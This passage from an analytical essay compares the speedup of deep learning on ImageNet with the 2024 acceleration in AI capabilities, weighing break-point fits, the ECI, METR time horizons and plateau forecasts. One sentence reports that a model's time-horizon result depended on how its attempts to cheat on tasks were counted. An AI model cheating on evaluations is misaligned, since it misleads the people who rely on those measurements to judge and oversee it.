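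By contrast, Hernandez and Brown suggest that a 2013 game-playing method, simply scaled up, could easily have needed a thousand times as much computation to reach AlphaGo's level. That is a thought experiment rather than a measurement, as is any claim that the older programs would have reached that level with enough hardware. Their one figure for the years after AlphaGo is that AlphaZero, another program from the same developers, matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of the training computation. This figure measures training computation rather than playing strength, and it comes from one research group over a short period, so it can't show whether progress in Go settled into a steady trend.

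### Steady gains from growing computing power

Constantin drew a general conclusion from the fields where deep learning worked. She argued that deep learning matters because it turns Moore's law, the long-running tendency of computing power per dollar to double about every two years, into steady gains in performance. Each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of Elo points, or cuts about the same proportion of errors. If $P$ is performance on such a scale and $C$ is the computing power behind it,

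$$P=a+k\ln C$$

where $a$ and $k$ are constants. If computing power grows at a continuous rate $g$ per year, performance improves by $kg$ each year. Under this model, progress speeds up when $g$ rises and becomes steady when $g$ stops rising. It goes back to its old rate only if $g$ does.

She predicted that improvement would be steady for a while and would not accelerate, because the algorithms "don't get smarter per GPU" when researchers add more of these chips to run them. That is true of a fixed algorithm, but researchers also replace their algorithms, and Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation the new ones saved.

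To hold performance constant, they trained their own copy of AlexNet, which had the right label among its five guesses 79.1% of the time, and then trained later networks until each did at least as well. They calculated the computation used to train each network by multiplying the number of arithmetic operations per photograph by the number of photographs in the training set and the number of passes through it. The table lists the networks that set a new record for efficiency.

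| Network | Year | Passes, reduction | Operations per pass, reduction | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more computation per pass than AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes to match it. By 2019, the total computation needed to reach AlexNet's level had fallen by a factor of 44, or by half every 16 months, according to Hernandez and Brown. Moore's law alone would have given an 11-fold improvement. They credit several innovations, including layers that omit many of the usual connections, a technique that keeps the numbers passing between layers in a stable range, and automated searches for better network designs.

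The training compute needed did not fall at quite a steady rate. Going by calendar years, it halved about every 11 months up to GoogLeNet and every 18 months from then until 2019. The factor of 44 also depends on how long AlexNet trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the factor to 30. A smoother schedule for the size of the weight adjustments often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

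A more important limitation is that the measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out any computation AlexNet saved compared with earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown think that first step may have been larger than the later ones. OpenAI, where both worked, described a pattern in which a new ability first takes a great deal of computation and refinements then greatly reduce the amount needed. In the terms used here, that would be a jump followed by a steady trend.

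With these savings added to Constantin's model, performance improves by $k(g+q)$ a year, where $q$ is the continuous rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed. A doubling of computing power every two years gives $g=0.35$, and a halving of the computation needed every 16 months gives $q=0.52$. Hardware and algorithms together would then make progress about two and a half times as fast as hardware alone. Steady progress would need both rates to hold. On ImageNet, the efficiency trend held up reasonably well, but the fall in errors slowed.

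### Three reasons a curve can flatten

Progress on a benchmark can slow because a one-time change of method has already produced its gains, because scores are near the test's ceiling, or because the growth rate of inputs such as computing power has stopped rising. Each cause implies a different forecast. In the first case, progress may speed up again with the next new method. In the second, progress may be continuing without showing up in the scores. In the third, progress should hold steady at the faster rate rather than fall back to the earlier one.

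The switch to deep networks can't explain the whole speedup on ImageNet. Most entrants had made the switch by 2013, but the largest proportional gains came in 2014 and 2015, from better network designs. AlexNet had 8 layers with adjustable weights, while the 2015 winner had 152. Its design made very deep networks much easier to train by having each block of layers learn a correction to its input instead of a whole new output.

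Later gains relied more on refinement. He, Zhang and colleagues (2018), an Amazon team unrelated to the 2015 winners, credited much of the recent progress to better training procedures. By combining several refinements, they raised the accuracy of a 50-layer network of the 2015 type from 75.3% to 79.3% with one guess per photograph. This cut errors by 16%, the same proportion by which the 2016 winners cut them, although the contest allowed five guesses. Refining an existing design could still produce sizeable gains, but no design after 2015 brought a yearly gain comparable to those of 2014 and 2015.

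The case for a ceiling starts from the 5.1% error of the better trained annotator, which the winning systems passed in 2015. If some photographs have wrong or debatable labels, even a system that recognises every object correctly will be marked wrong on some of them. Suppose, for illustration, that this makes errors unavoidable on 1.5% of the photographs. The avoidable error would then have fallen by 46% a year from 2012 to 2015 and by 40% a year in 2016 and 2017. The total error fell by 39% and 21% a year over the same periods, so the assumption removes most of the slowdown. A clearer example of a ceiling is MNIST, a test of handwritten digits from 1998 and the possible exception among Constantin's benchmarks. Its best error halved to 0.4% in about five years, then took roughly another fifteen to halve again.

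There is little sign that a shortage of entries or computation caused the ImageNet slowdown. According to Park and colleagues, the number of entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 157 in 2015 and 172 in 2016, so the contest had its most entries in the year when proportional progress was slowest since 2011. Hernandez and Brown also cite an estimate that the computation used in AI's largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, though most of those runs were not for ImageNet. The remaining explanations are a shortage of new designs and an approaching ceiling on ImageNet results. The steady fall in the computation needed to train a network to an old standard somewhat favours the ceiling, because it means that methods were still improving. But this evidence is not conclusive, because reaching an old standard with less computation is easier than setting a new one.

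Error rates in conversational speech recognition also levelled off, and the cause is clearer, but this happened before deep learning. The main limit was the old method, because deep networks lowered the error rate without any extra training speech. The test could not have been the limit, since later systems' error rates fell far below the plateau. The Switchboard figures show no slowdown from 2012 to 2016.

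Without a series of Go ratings that continues after AlphaGo, we can't tell whether progress in Go flattened. If it did, saturation is an unlikely reason, because Elo ratings compare players with one another and have no maximum score. In translation, the BLEU scores that Constantin gathered don't establish that a speedup occurred. The computation needed for training did fall quickly, however. Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer, a 2017 translation system, surpassed a 2014 system with 61 times less computation.

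The evidence therefore doesn't show that earlier speedups usually settled into steady trends. Only ImageNet has yearly results from before and after its breakthrough, and its progress slowed on two of the three scales. That slower period lasted only two years before the contest ended, and part of the slowdown may be due to a ceiling on scores. The speech record ends while progress is still fast, and the Go record lacks the years needed to tell whether progress settled. A forecaster using Laplace's rule has at most one case to count.

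## The size and shape of the recent speedup

There is more data on the recent speedup than on ImageNet, which had only eight yearly winners. Epoch AI tracked the highest ECI score from December 2021 to December 2025, and 17 of 149 models set a new record. Two straight lines that meet in April 2024 fit those records well. The first rises 8.3 points a year and the second 15.5, so progress became nearly twice as fast.

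Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on the scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A 20-point gain would take about 29 months at the old rate and under 16 months at the new one.

Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, but by less and somewhat later. Epoch AI estimates that the growth rate rose by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

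### How the fit finds a break

The fitting program finds the break by trial. For each candidate date $\tau$, it fits a bent line:

$$\text{ECI}(t)=a+b\,t+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

The line rises by $b$ points a year before $\tau$, when the last term is zero, and by $b+c$ points a year afterwards. For each $\tau$, the program finds the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that give the smallest sum of squared distances between the line and the 17 records. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for $\tau$ and kept the one with the smallest sum, 8 April 2024.

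A search like this always returns a date, even if the true trend never bends, because a bent line can fit any data at least as well as a straight one. So the bend has to improve the fit by more than its extra flexibility would. Two standard scores, AIC and BIC, add a penalty for flexibility to a measure of misfit $M$:

$$\text{AIC}=M+2k,\qquad \text{BIC}=M+k\ln n$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable quantities and $n$ is the number of data points, 17 in this case. Lower scores are better.

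| | One straight line | Two lines that meet |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable quantities | 2 | 4 |
| Misfit | 44.8 | 35.6 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

Fitting two lines instead of one reduces the misfit by 9.2, while the extra penalty is 4 under AIC and a little under 6 under BIC. The two-line fit therefore scores better on both, though not by much. Epoch AI calculates from the BIC scores that the data are 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one. Someone who started with odds of 4 to 1 against a break would end up at about 1.4 to 1 in favour.

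To see how far the result depended on particular models, the researchers resampled the data at random thousands of times and repeated the fit. Two lines scored better than one in 90% of these samples by AIC and in about 80% by BIC. The size and timing of the speedup are less certain than the speedup itself. The 90% interval runs from 6 to 11 points a year for the old rate and from 13 to 18 for the new one. Progress may have become anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times as fast, and the break may have come anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024.

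The old rate is the weaker of the two estimates, because few benchmarks from before 2023 are still useful for comparing models. Epoch's researchers relaxed their usual rules to include those years, and they advise caution with the scores. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scores 104, with an interval from 82 to 110. Four of the 17 records come from before 2023, and they rise by almost 15 points in just over three months. From the last of them, GPT-3.5 in March 2022, to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record rose by only about 4 points a year. The old rate of 8 points a year therefore depends partly on rapid progress, or measurement error, at the start of the series. Leaving out the early models would not remove the speedup, according to Epoch AI, and could, judging by these numbers, make it look larger.

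### Four measures and eight curves

Comparing one line with two leaves out the possibility that progress accelerated smoothly and never had a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, took up that question with four measures of progress:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, which the researchers built from results on individual questions in several mathematics tests
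- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

They fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a+bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model | Constant for each type, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with an optional break | One or two linear segments | Constant, with at most one change |
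| Log-augmented | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises, in a way that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at date $t_0$ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers tested each curve on models it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, they fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of the following six months. They then added the next model, refitted the curves and made new predictions, repeating this to the end of the data.

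They also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions were the same in all four. One version used only models that set records, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values. One kept the record flat between record-setting models, and the other filled the gaps with a gradual rise, which guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

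The study found strong evidence of a speedup on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across these three measures. Reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

But several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, and the researchers could not determine a growth rate precisely. The split into two types of model also benefited somewhat from hindsight. It was clear by 2026 that reasoning models had mattered, but a forecaster in June 2024 would not have known to fit a separate trend line for them.

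WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting best. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may not have sped up, because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at problems with so few attempts and no tools. Alternatively, it suggests there may have been a speedup the test could not detect, since only about a year of WeirdML results comes from before the reasoning models.

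The first explanation would limit what we can learn from the other three measures. They mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, which makes these fields natural targets for reinforcement learning. The researchers warn that tasks with less checkable answers may not have had the same speedup. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since tested models on some tasks of that kind. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are still weak at such work, but one round of testing cannot show whether they are improving at it faster than before.

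### Whether the speedup began before reasoning models

The best-fitting break in the ECI comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and the 90% interval for its date ends before their release. The speedup therefore seems to have begun too early for these models to have caused it.

Part of the answer is that the method requires the two lines to meet. If the scores jump, the best fit may therefore start rising faster before the jump. A later analysis by Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, which makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, their line stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The reasoning line rises 7.8 points a year faster, so the two lines, extended backwards, cross 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A jump and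 a speedup that both began in September could therefore look like a speedup that began in the spring.

A problem with one model's date had a smaller effect. The data behind the April break list Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. The later data separate two versions of the model, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from September that scored 132.7. With this corrected, the same procedure puts the best break in mid-May, about five weeks later but still well before September.

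There is also some evidence that progress quickened before the reasoning models. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus 126.5 in February 2024, so the record barely moved for almost a year. A year later GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model either, scored 137.6, a gain of 11 points. The average of 6 points a year for such models therefore combines a nearly flat year with one almost as fast as the reasoning trend. However, GPT-4's interval runs from 121 to 130, so the first year may have been less flat than it looks.

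Developers used more reinforcement learning, let models do more computation for each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning, all at about the same time. Epoch AI notes that these changes overlapped, so splitting the models by type cannot separate their effects. Heavier reinforcement learning could have improved models that did not yet write long chains of reasoning. That would explain an early start to the speedup, but this is a guess, because developers published little about their training in those months.

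Whether the speedup had one cause or several matters more for a comparison with ImageNet than whether it began in April or September. If a single new method produced it, the gains could run out as that method matures, but if there were several causes, one could fade while the others continued.

### A straight line since September 2024

The ECI so far best fits a steady faster rate, the second of the three outcomes described earlier, rather than a return to the old rate or continued acceleration. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record score among reasoning models had risen in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Thirteen reasoning models set records within their group, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

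Splitting this period at GPT-5 gives two parts of nearly equal length. If progress had kept accelerating, the second part should be steeper.

| Period | Gain in ECI | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | 13.4 | 329 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 12.5 | 306 | 14.9 |

The two rates are almost identical, and both are more than twice the rate for non-reasoning models. Other dates would give different rates. The record rose at 21 points a year from October 2025 to April 2026, but by less than one point over the next seven weeks. New models arrive in bursts, so a few months of data cannot show that progress has sped up or slowed down.

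Even 21 months is short compared with ImageNet, where proportional progress stayed fast for four years before it slowed. A forecaster looking at ImageNet 21 months after AlexNet would have seen no sign of the slowdown. The straight line in the ECI shows that the recent speedup has lasted and that the index has not clearly accelerated further, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown in 2027 or 2028.

### The forecast of a plateau

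A plateau would be worse than a return to the old rate, because progress would nearly stop. None of the eight curves in the April study levels off completely. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted curves that do, and argued that the data on time horizons support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth.

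The paper uses S-shaped curves, in which growth speeds up until an inflection point and then slows. One of them, fitted to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

Their second model has two S-curves. The function $b(d)$ is the base ability of a model released on date $d$, and $r(d)$ is the additional ability that training in reasoning gives it. The horizon is

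$$h(d)=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\big)$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants and $r(d)$ counts as zero for a model that does not reason. Because the two abilities multiply, a sequence of short-lived waves can look like one long exponential. Suppose that better base models raise the horizon tenfold over three years and then stop improving, and that reasoning raises it tenfold again over the next three. The horizon has grown a hundredfold along what looks like a single steady trend, but it will stop growing unless a third wave begins.

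In Ge and colleagues' fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. They acknowledge that the outcome depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, which curve fitting cannot predict.

Their argument resembles the first of the three explanations for a flattening benchmark, in which a one-time change of method has already produced its gains. The idea is reasonable, but the fit is weak evidence for it. The single S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but only the S-curve was chosen to minimise that error. METR instead fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a model the same weight whether its horizon is five minutes or three hours.

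When the horizon is measured in plain minutes, the newest models dominate the result. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 162 minutes, adds about 260 to the total squared error, while a 50% miss on GPT-4, which has a horizon of about five minutes, adds about 7. Six years of exponential growth therefore have little influence on where the S-curve bends. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison of errors isn't fair. They also list as limitations the small sample, the larger number of adjustable parameters in their two-part model and the lack of any test on later data.

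The single curve has failed such a test against models released since then. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. Record-setting models from around June 2025 had horizons of between one and a half and two hours, so the single curve has a ceiling of three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 4.8 hours in Epoch AI's table, though with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

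The two-part model needs a different test because it predicted fast growth until mid-2026, roughly matching METR's original trend of a doubling every seven months. At that pace, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the time horizon would reach about six hours in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon more than twice that long five months earlier, so the forecast was too low even before its predicted plateau.

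The evidence after July is harder to interpret, partly because time horizons have become difficult to measure. METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November using longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America describes the finding as continued exponential growth in some abilities. That is evidence against a plateau starting in July, although four months is too short to rule out one that begins gradually.

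New data from OpenAI also bear on the claim that base ability has levelled off. A base model is a language model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns only to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's measurements of how well its base models predict a fixed set of text that they had not trained on. The measure is log-perplexity:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

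Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the $i$-th piece of text before seeing it, and $N$ is the number of pieces. Better predictions give a lower $L$.

The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to it and finds a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct text rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% after it.

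The slow years fit the view of Ge and colleagues that base models were improving little in 2024 and 2025, and the idea that the speedup of 2024 came mainly from later stages of training. But OpenAI's data show a recovery, which the S-curve for base ability doesn't allow after its inflection point. Raschka (2026) read the figures the same way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

### Signs of a second speedup in 2026

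If a sevenfold increase in the rate at which base models improve carried over to what finished models can do, it would be a second speedup. The ECI shows no comparable change. From February to June 2026, the highest ECI score rose at about 18 points a year, somewhat above the trend of 14 but slower than in some other short periods. The log-perplexity data also come only from OpenAI and cover only its own code, and the faster trend depends on the few models released since the break. Better prediction of that code may do little to raise ECI scores, or may raise them only after developers have trained the new base models further.

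The first claims of a second speedup came in the spring, with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It followed Claude Opus 4.6 by only two months. Todd found that the evidence for a speedup depended on the index used. Outside analysts estimated an ECI of about 161 for Mythos, close to the existing trend. But on Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months, or in three if its full release took another month.

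Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more programming and other tasks that require a model to act over many steps, while mathematics matters more at the top of Epoch's. A reader of his post had a simpler explanation. Both estimates used the same data from Anthropic, the reader said, but one compared Mythos only with Anthropic's earlier models and the other with models from every company.

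If the reader is right, Anthropic was catching up. In November 2025 its best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 3 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the record. Over those months Anthropic's best score rose by 23 points a year, while the overall record rose by 17. A company that starts behind and finishes ahead must improve faster than the frontier, so its progress can speed up even if the frontier's does not.

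Revenue shows a similar effect. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, and it would have done so even if each company had kept growing at a constant rate.

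Todd considered four explanations for the results on Anthropic's index. Mythos might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute that it could not keep increasing at the same pace. Models might have learned general skills for long tasks, which would make each further increase in task length easier. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. He thought the first two were the most plausible. The second would make Mythos a one-time jump, while either of the last two could mean a lasting speedup.

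One test he proposed was whether the next one or two major models would also be above the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, was 1.6 points above the line that Epoch AI later fitted, and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 above it. Both gaps are well within the normal scatter, although Epoch AI included both models in the fit, which pulls the line towards them. By this test, the public record up to June does not show a second speedup.

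Unreleased models could change this assessment. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's November study of Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate.

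Progress looks slower in measurements of everyday work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with OpenAI's records of what its models accomplish in the company's own research. From June to October 2026, the length of task the models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied.

Growth looks faster at lower success rates. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeeded in March on an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they succeeded on 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete around a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. This is consistent with a fast trend, but two dates cannot show whether the trend is becoming steeper. Even in October,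 the agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

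## How changes in testing affect the comparison

The ImageNet contest measured progress once a year, using one hidden test set and one scoring rule. The task stayed the same except for some changes to the categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests, so the winning error rates from 2013 and 2016 are directly comparable.

The recent record combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. New ones keep appearing because, according to Second Thoughts, models learn to ace a benchmark almost as soon as it is released, and somebody then writes a harder one whose scores are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's collection, which Ho and colleagues used, favours benchmarks that models have not yet saturated. Epoch AI ran five of these itself under consistent conditions. The other results came from outside sources, which often gave different models different prompts, tools or amounts of computation. If a model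 had several scores on one benchmark, the researchers kept the highest.

Keeping each model's highest score and improving the tools models are given can both exaggerate recent progress. The best of ten noisy scores is usually higher than the best of two, so keeping the highest favors the models tested most. If testers have learned to give models better tools, part of the rise in the index is due to the tools. Luck mattered little on ImageNet because the test set was so large.

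The change in tests also affects how a speedup appears to end. Scores on a fixed test such as ImageNet level off as they near the maximum, but the ECI has no maximum because it keeps adding harder tests. If ImageNet's slowdown came partly from this limit, we shouldn't expect the same slowdown in the ECI, and not seeing one would be little evidence about whether the underlying progress will slow down.

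### A false surge

Scores on a single benchmark can also accelerate while ability improves at a steady rate. Suppose the best model's ability rises by one unit every year, and a benchmark has difficulty 3 and slope 1.5 on the logistic curve from the first section.

| Year | Ability | Expected score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 18% | 13 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 32 |
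| 4 | 4 | 82% | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 95% | 13 |

A chart of the scores would show a breakthrough around year 3 and a wall after year 4. In fact ability rose at the same rate throughout. If $p$ is the score, turning the formula around recovers the ability:

$$C=D+\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 18% gives an estimated ability of 2, and a score of 82% gives 4. The conversion is much less reliable for scores near 0% or 100%. A one-point error in a score of 95% shifts the estimated ability about six times as much as a one-point error at 50%.

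The conversion also requires the benchmark's difficulty and slope. One series of scores isn't enough to determine these, but scores on other benchmarks help. Suppose a harder test with the same slope appears in year 4, and that year's model scores 82% on the old test and 5% on the new one. The log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are about 1.5 and −3. Dividing the gap of 4.5 by the slope of 1.5 puts the new test 3 units above the old one, at difficulty 6. The new test can then be used to measure progress that barely changes the old score. Between years 5 and 6, the old score rises only from 95% to 99%, while the new one rises from 18% to 50%.

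ImageNet's speedup and later slowdown both still appear when the winning entries' error rates are converted in the same way. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.12 in 2011, by an average of 0.56 a year from 2012 to 2015, and by 0.24 a year in 2016 and 2017.

### What the correction assumes

A composite index must assume that one number can describe a model's ability, and that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, though the curve may be shifted or stretched. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that the second assumption creates the distances the index is supposed to measure. On a benchmark with slope 1, for example, the logistic curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of ability.

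The data give little reason to prefer one curve over the other. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that flattens abruptly at 0% and 100%. It accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well.

Lewis thinks that swapping one curve for another would change only the details. Replacing every model's ECI with its rank gives a similar picture, with a correlation of about 0.97. He worries more about the requirement that all benchmarks share one shape. If newer benchmarks respond to ability differently from older ones, an index could rise steadily while the models' improvement was slowing down or speeding up.

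The ImageNet record has a simpler version of the same problem. When progress was fastest depends on whether it is measured in percentage points, logarithms or photographs per error. An analyst using one benchmark chooses the scale openly, but in a composite index the choice is built into the fitting.

Ho and colleagues also removed random subsets of benchmarks 100 times. The median rate of progress over the whole period was 0.54 units a year, compared with the original estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. So the average rate doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks, although the researchers didn't test the change of rate in 2024 this way.

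### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They made the models' ability rise steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. A typical run had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. Each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and they discarded scores too close to 0% or 100%.

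They then estimated the abilities from the scores alone, fitted two lines to the record-setting models, and compared the slopes. They counted a speedup as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set ratio. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all models had sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. The size of the speedup had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

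The ImageNet contest was held once a year, so if the rate of progress had doubled just after one contest, the results would not have shown it until the next. Even then, one good result could have been a one-time jump rather than a lasting speedup. Results now arrive more often, so a change in the rate should show up sooner. Ho and colleagues tested for speedups, however, so their method may not detect a slowdown as quickly.

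Trying to detect a speedup early increases the risk of false alarms. On simulated data with no speedup, the method reported one in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would be at most 2.6 times as likely with a doubling as without one. Someone who started with odds of 4 to 1 against a doubling would still be at about 3 to 2 against after an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend using alarms only as a reason to investigate.

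On the real data, the procedure found that progress was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. This is below the threshold of 2, so the procedure would not have flagged the speedup that this comparison is about. The simulation's conditions were also easier than real ones, because each simulated model had a single ability and was tested on randomly chosen benchmarks. Real testers choose benchmarks that they expect to be informative about the newest models.

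### Whether the index and the time horizon confirm each other

Progress on METR's coding tasks also sped up in 2024, and many readers take this as confirmation of the speedup in the ECI. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the faster trend on its tasks could be an artefact of which tasks were chosen, and uses the ECI as a sanity check. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also presents the two accelerations as consistent.

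The two estimates of the speedup match fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon in minutes is roughly $\exp(3.69\,C-4.58)$, where $C$ is ability on their scale. By that formula, their rates correspond to a horizon that doubled every 6.4 months before April 2024 and every 3.3 months after. METR's data suggested a change from about seven months to four.

Lewis thinks the same artefact may affect both measures. Testers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning around the time the first reasoning models appeared. If those benchmarks suit the new models especially well, adding them weights the index towards what the models do best. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones in the ECI's fit, or about twice as steep without a penalty that holds the slopes down. A steeper slope means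 that scores rise more for a given gain in ability.

METR's task set is similarly divided. About a quarter of its tasks are single actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest are longer pieces of work. A long task is roughly a chain of short ones, so small improvements on each step compound. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 12% to 36%. Models therefore seem to improve faster once they have mastered the short tasks and their scores depend mainly on the long ones. Lewis points out that METR's trend steepens at about this point.

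He also reports that counting every short task Claude Opus 4.6 failed as a pass lowers its time horizon by about a quarter. METR fits one curve to all the tasks, and failures on short tasks make that curve flatter. Counting them as passes makes it steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Passing more tests can therefore lower a model's score, which means the measure does not treat the two groups of tasks alike.

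Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive". The fit is meant partly to correct for differences in slope, so steeper slopes on newer benchmarks are a problem only if it does this badly. Older benchmarks may also have low estimated slopes only because most results come from recent models, which score near the ceiling on them. METR bases each task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it, so the choice of AI models cannot affect that difficulty.

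Comparing models released in the same months gives a stronger reply. As the previous section explained, reasoning models have improved by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, and other models by 6. If steeper benchmarks alone had caused the speedup, both kinds of model should have seemed to speed up. This reply is incomplete, because weaker models' scores depend more on older benchmarks, and a shift towards testing reasoning would favour reasoning models in particular. But if that shift explains the gap, reasoning models really are improving faster at reasoning tasks, and the only mistake is to call this faster progress in general.

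WeirdML V2, the recent measure most like ImageNet, gives the objection some support. It has a single set of tasks, so it doesn't need to link results from old and new tests. It was also the only one of Epoch AI's four measures that showed no speedup, though its short early record may explain that. A forecaster should treat the ECI and the time horizon as overlapping evidence. If both exaggerate the progress of the newest models in the way Lewis suggests, the recent speedup is smaller than it looks.

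### ImageNet models on new photographs

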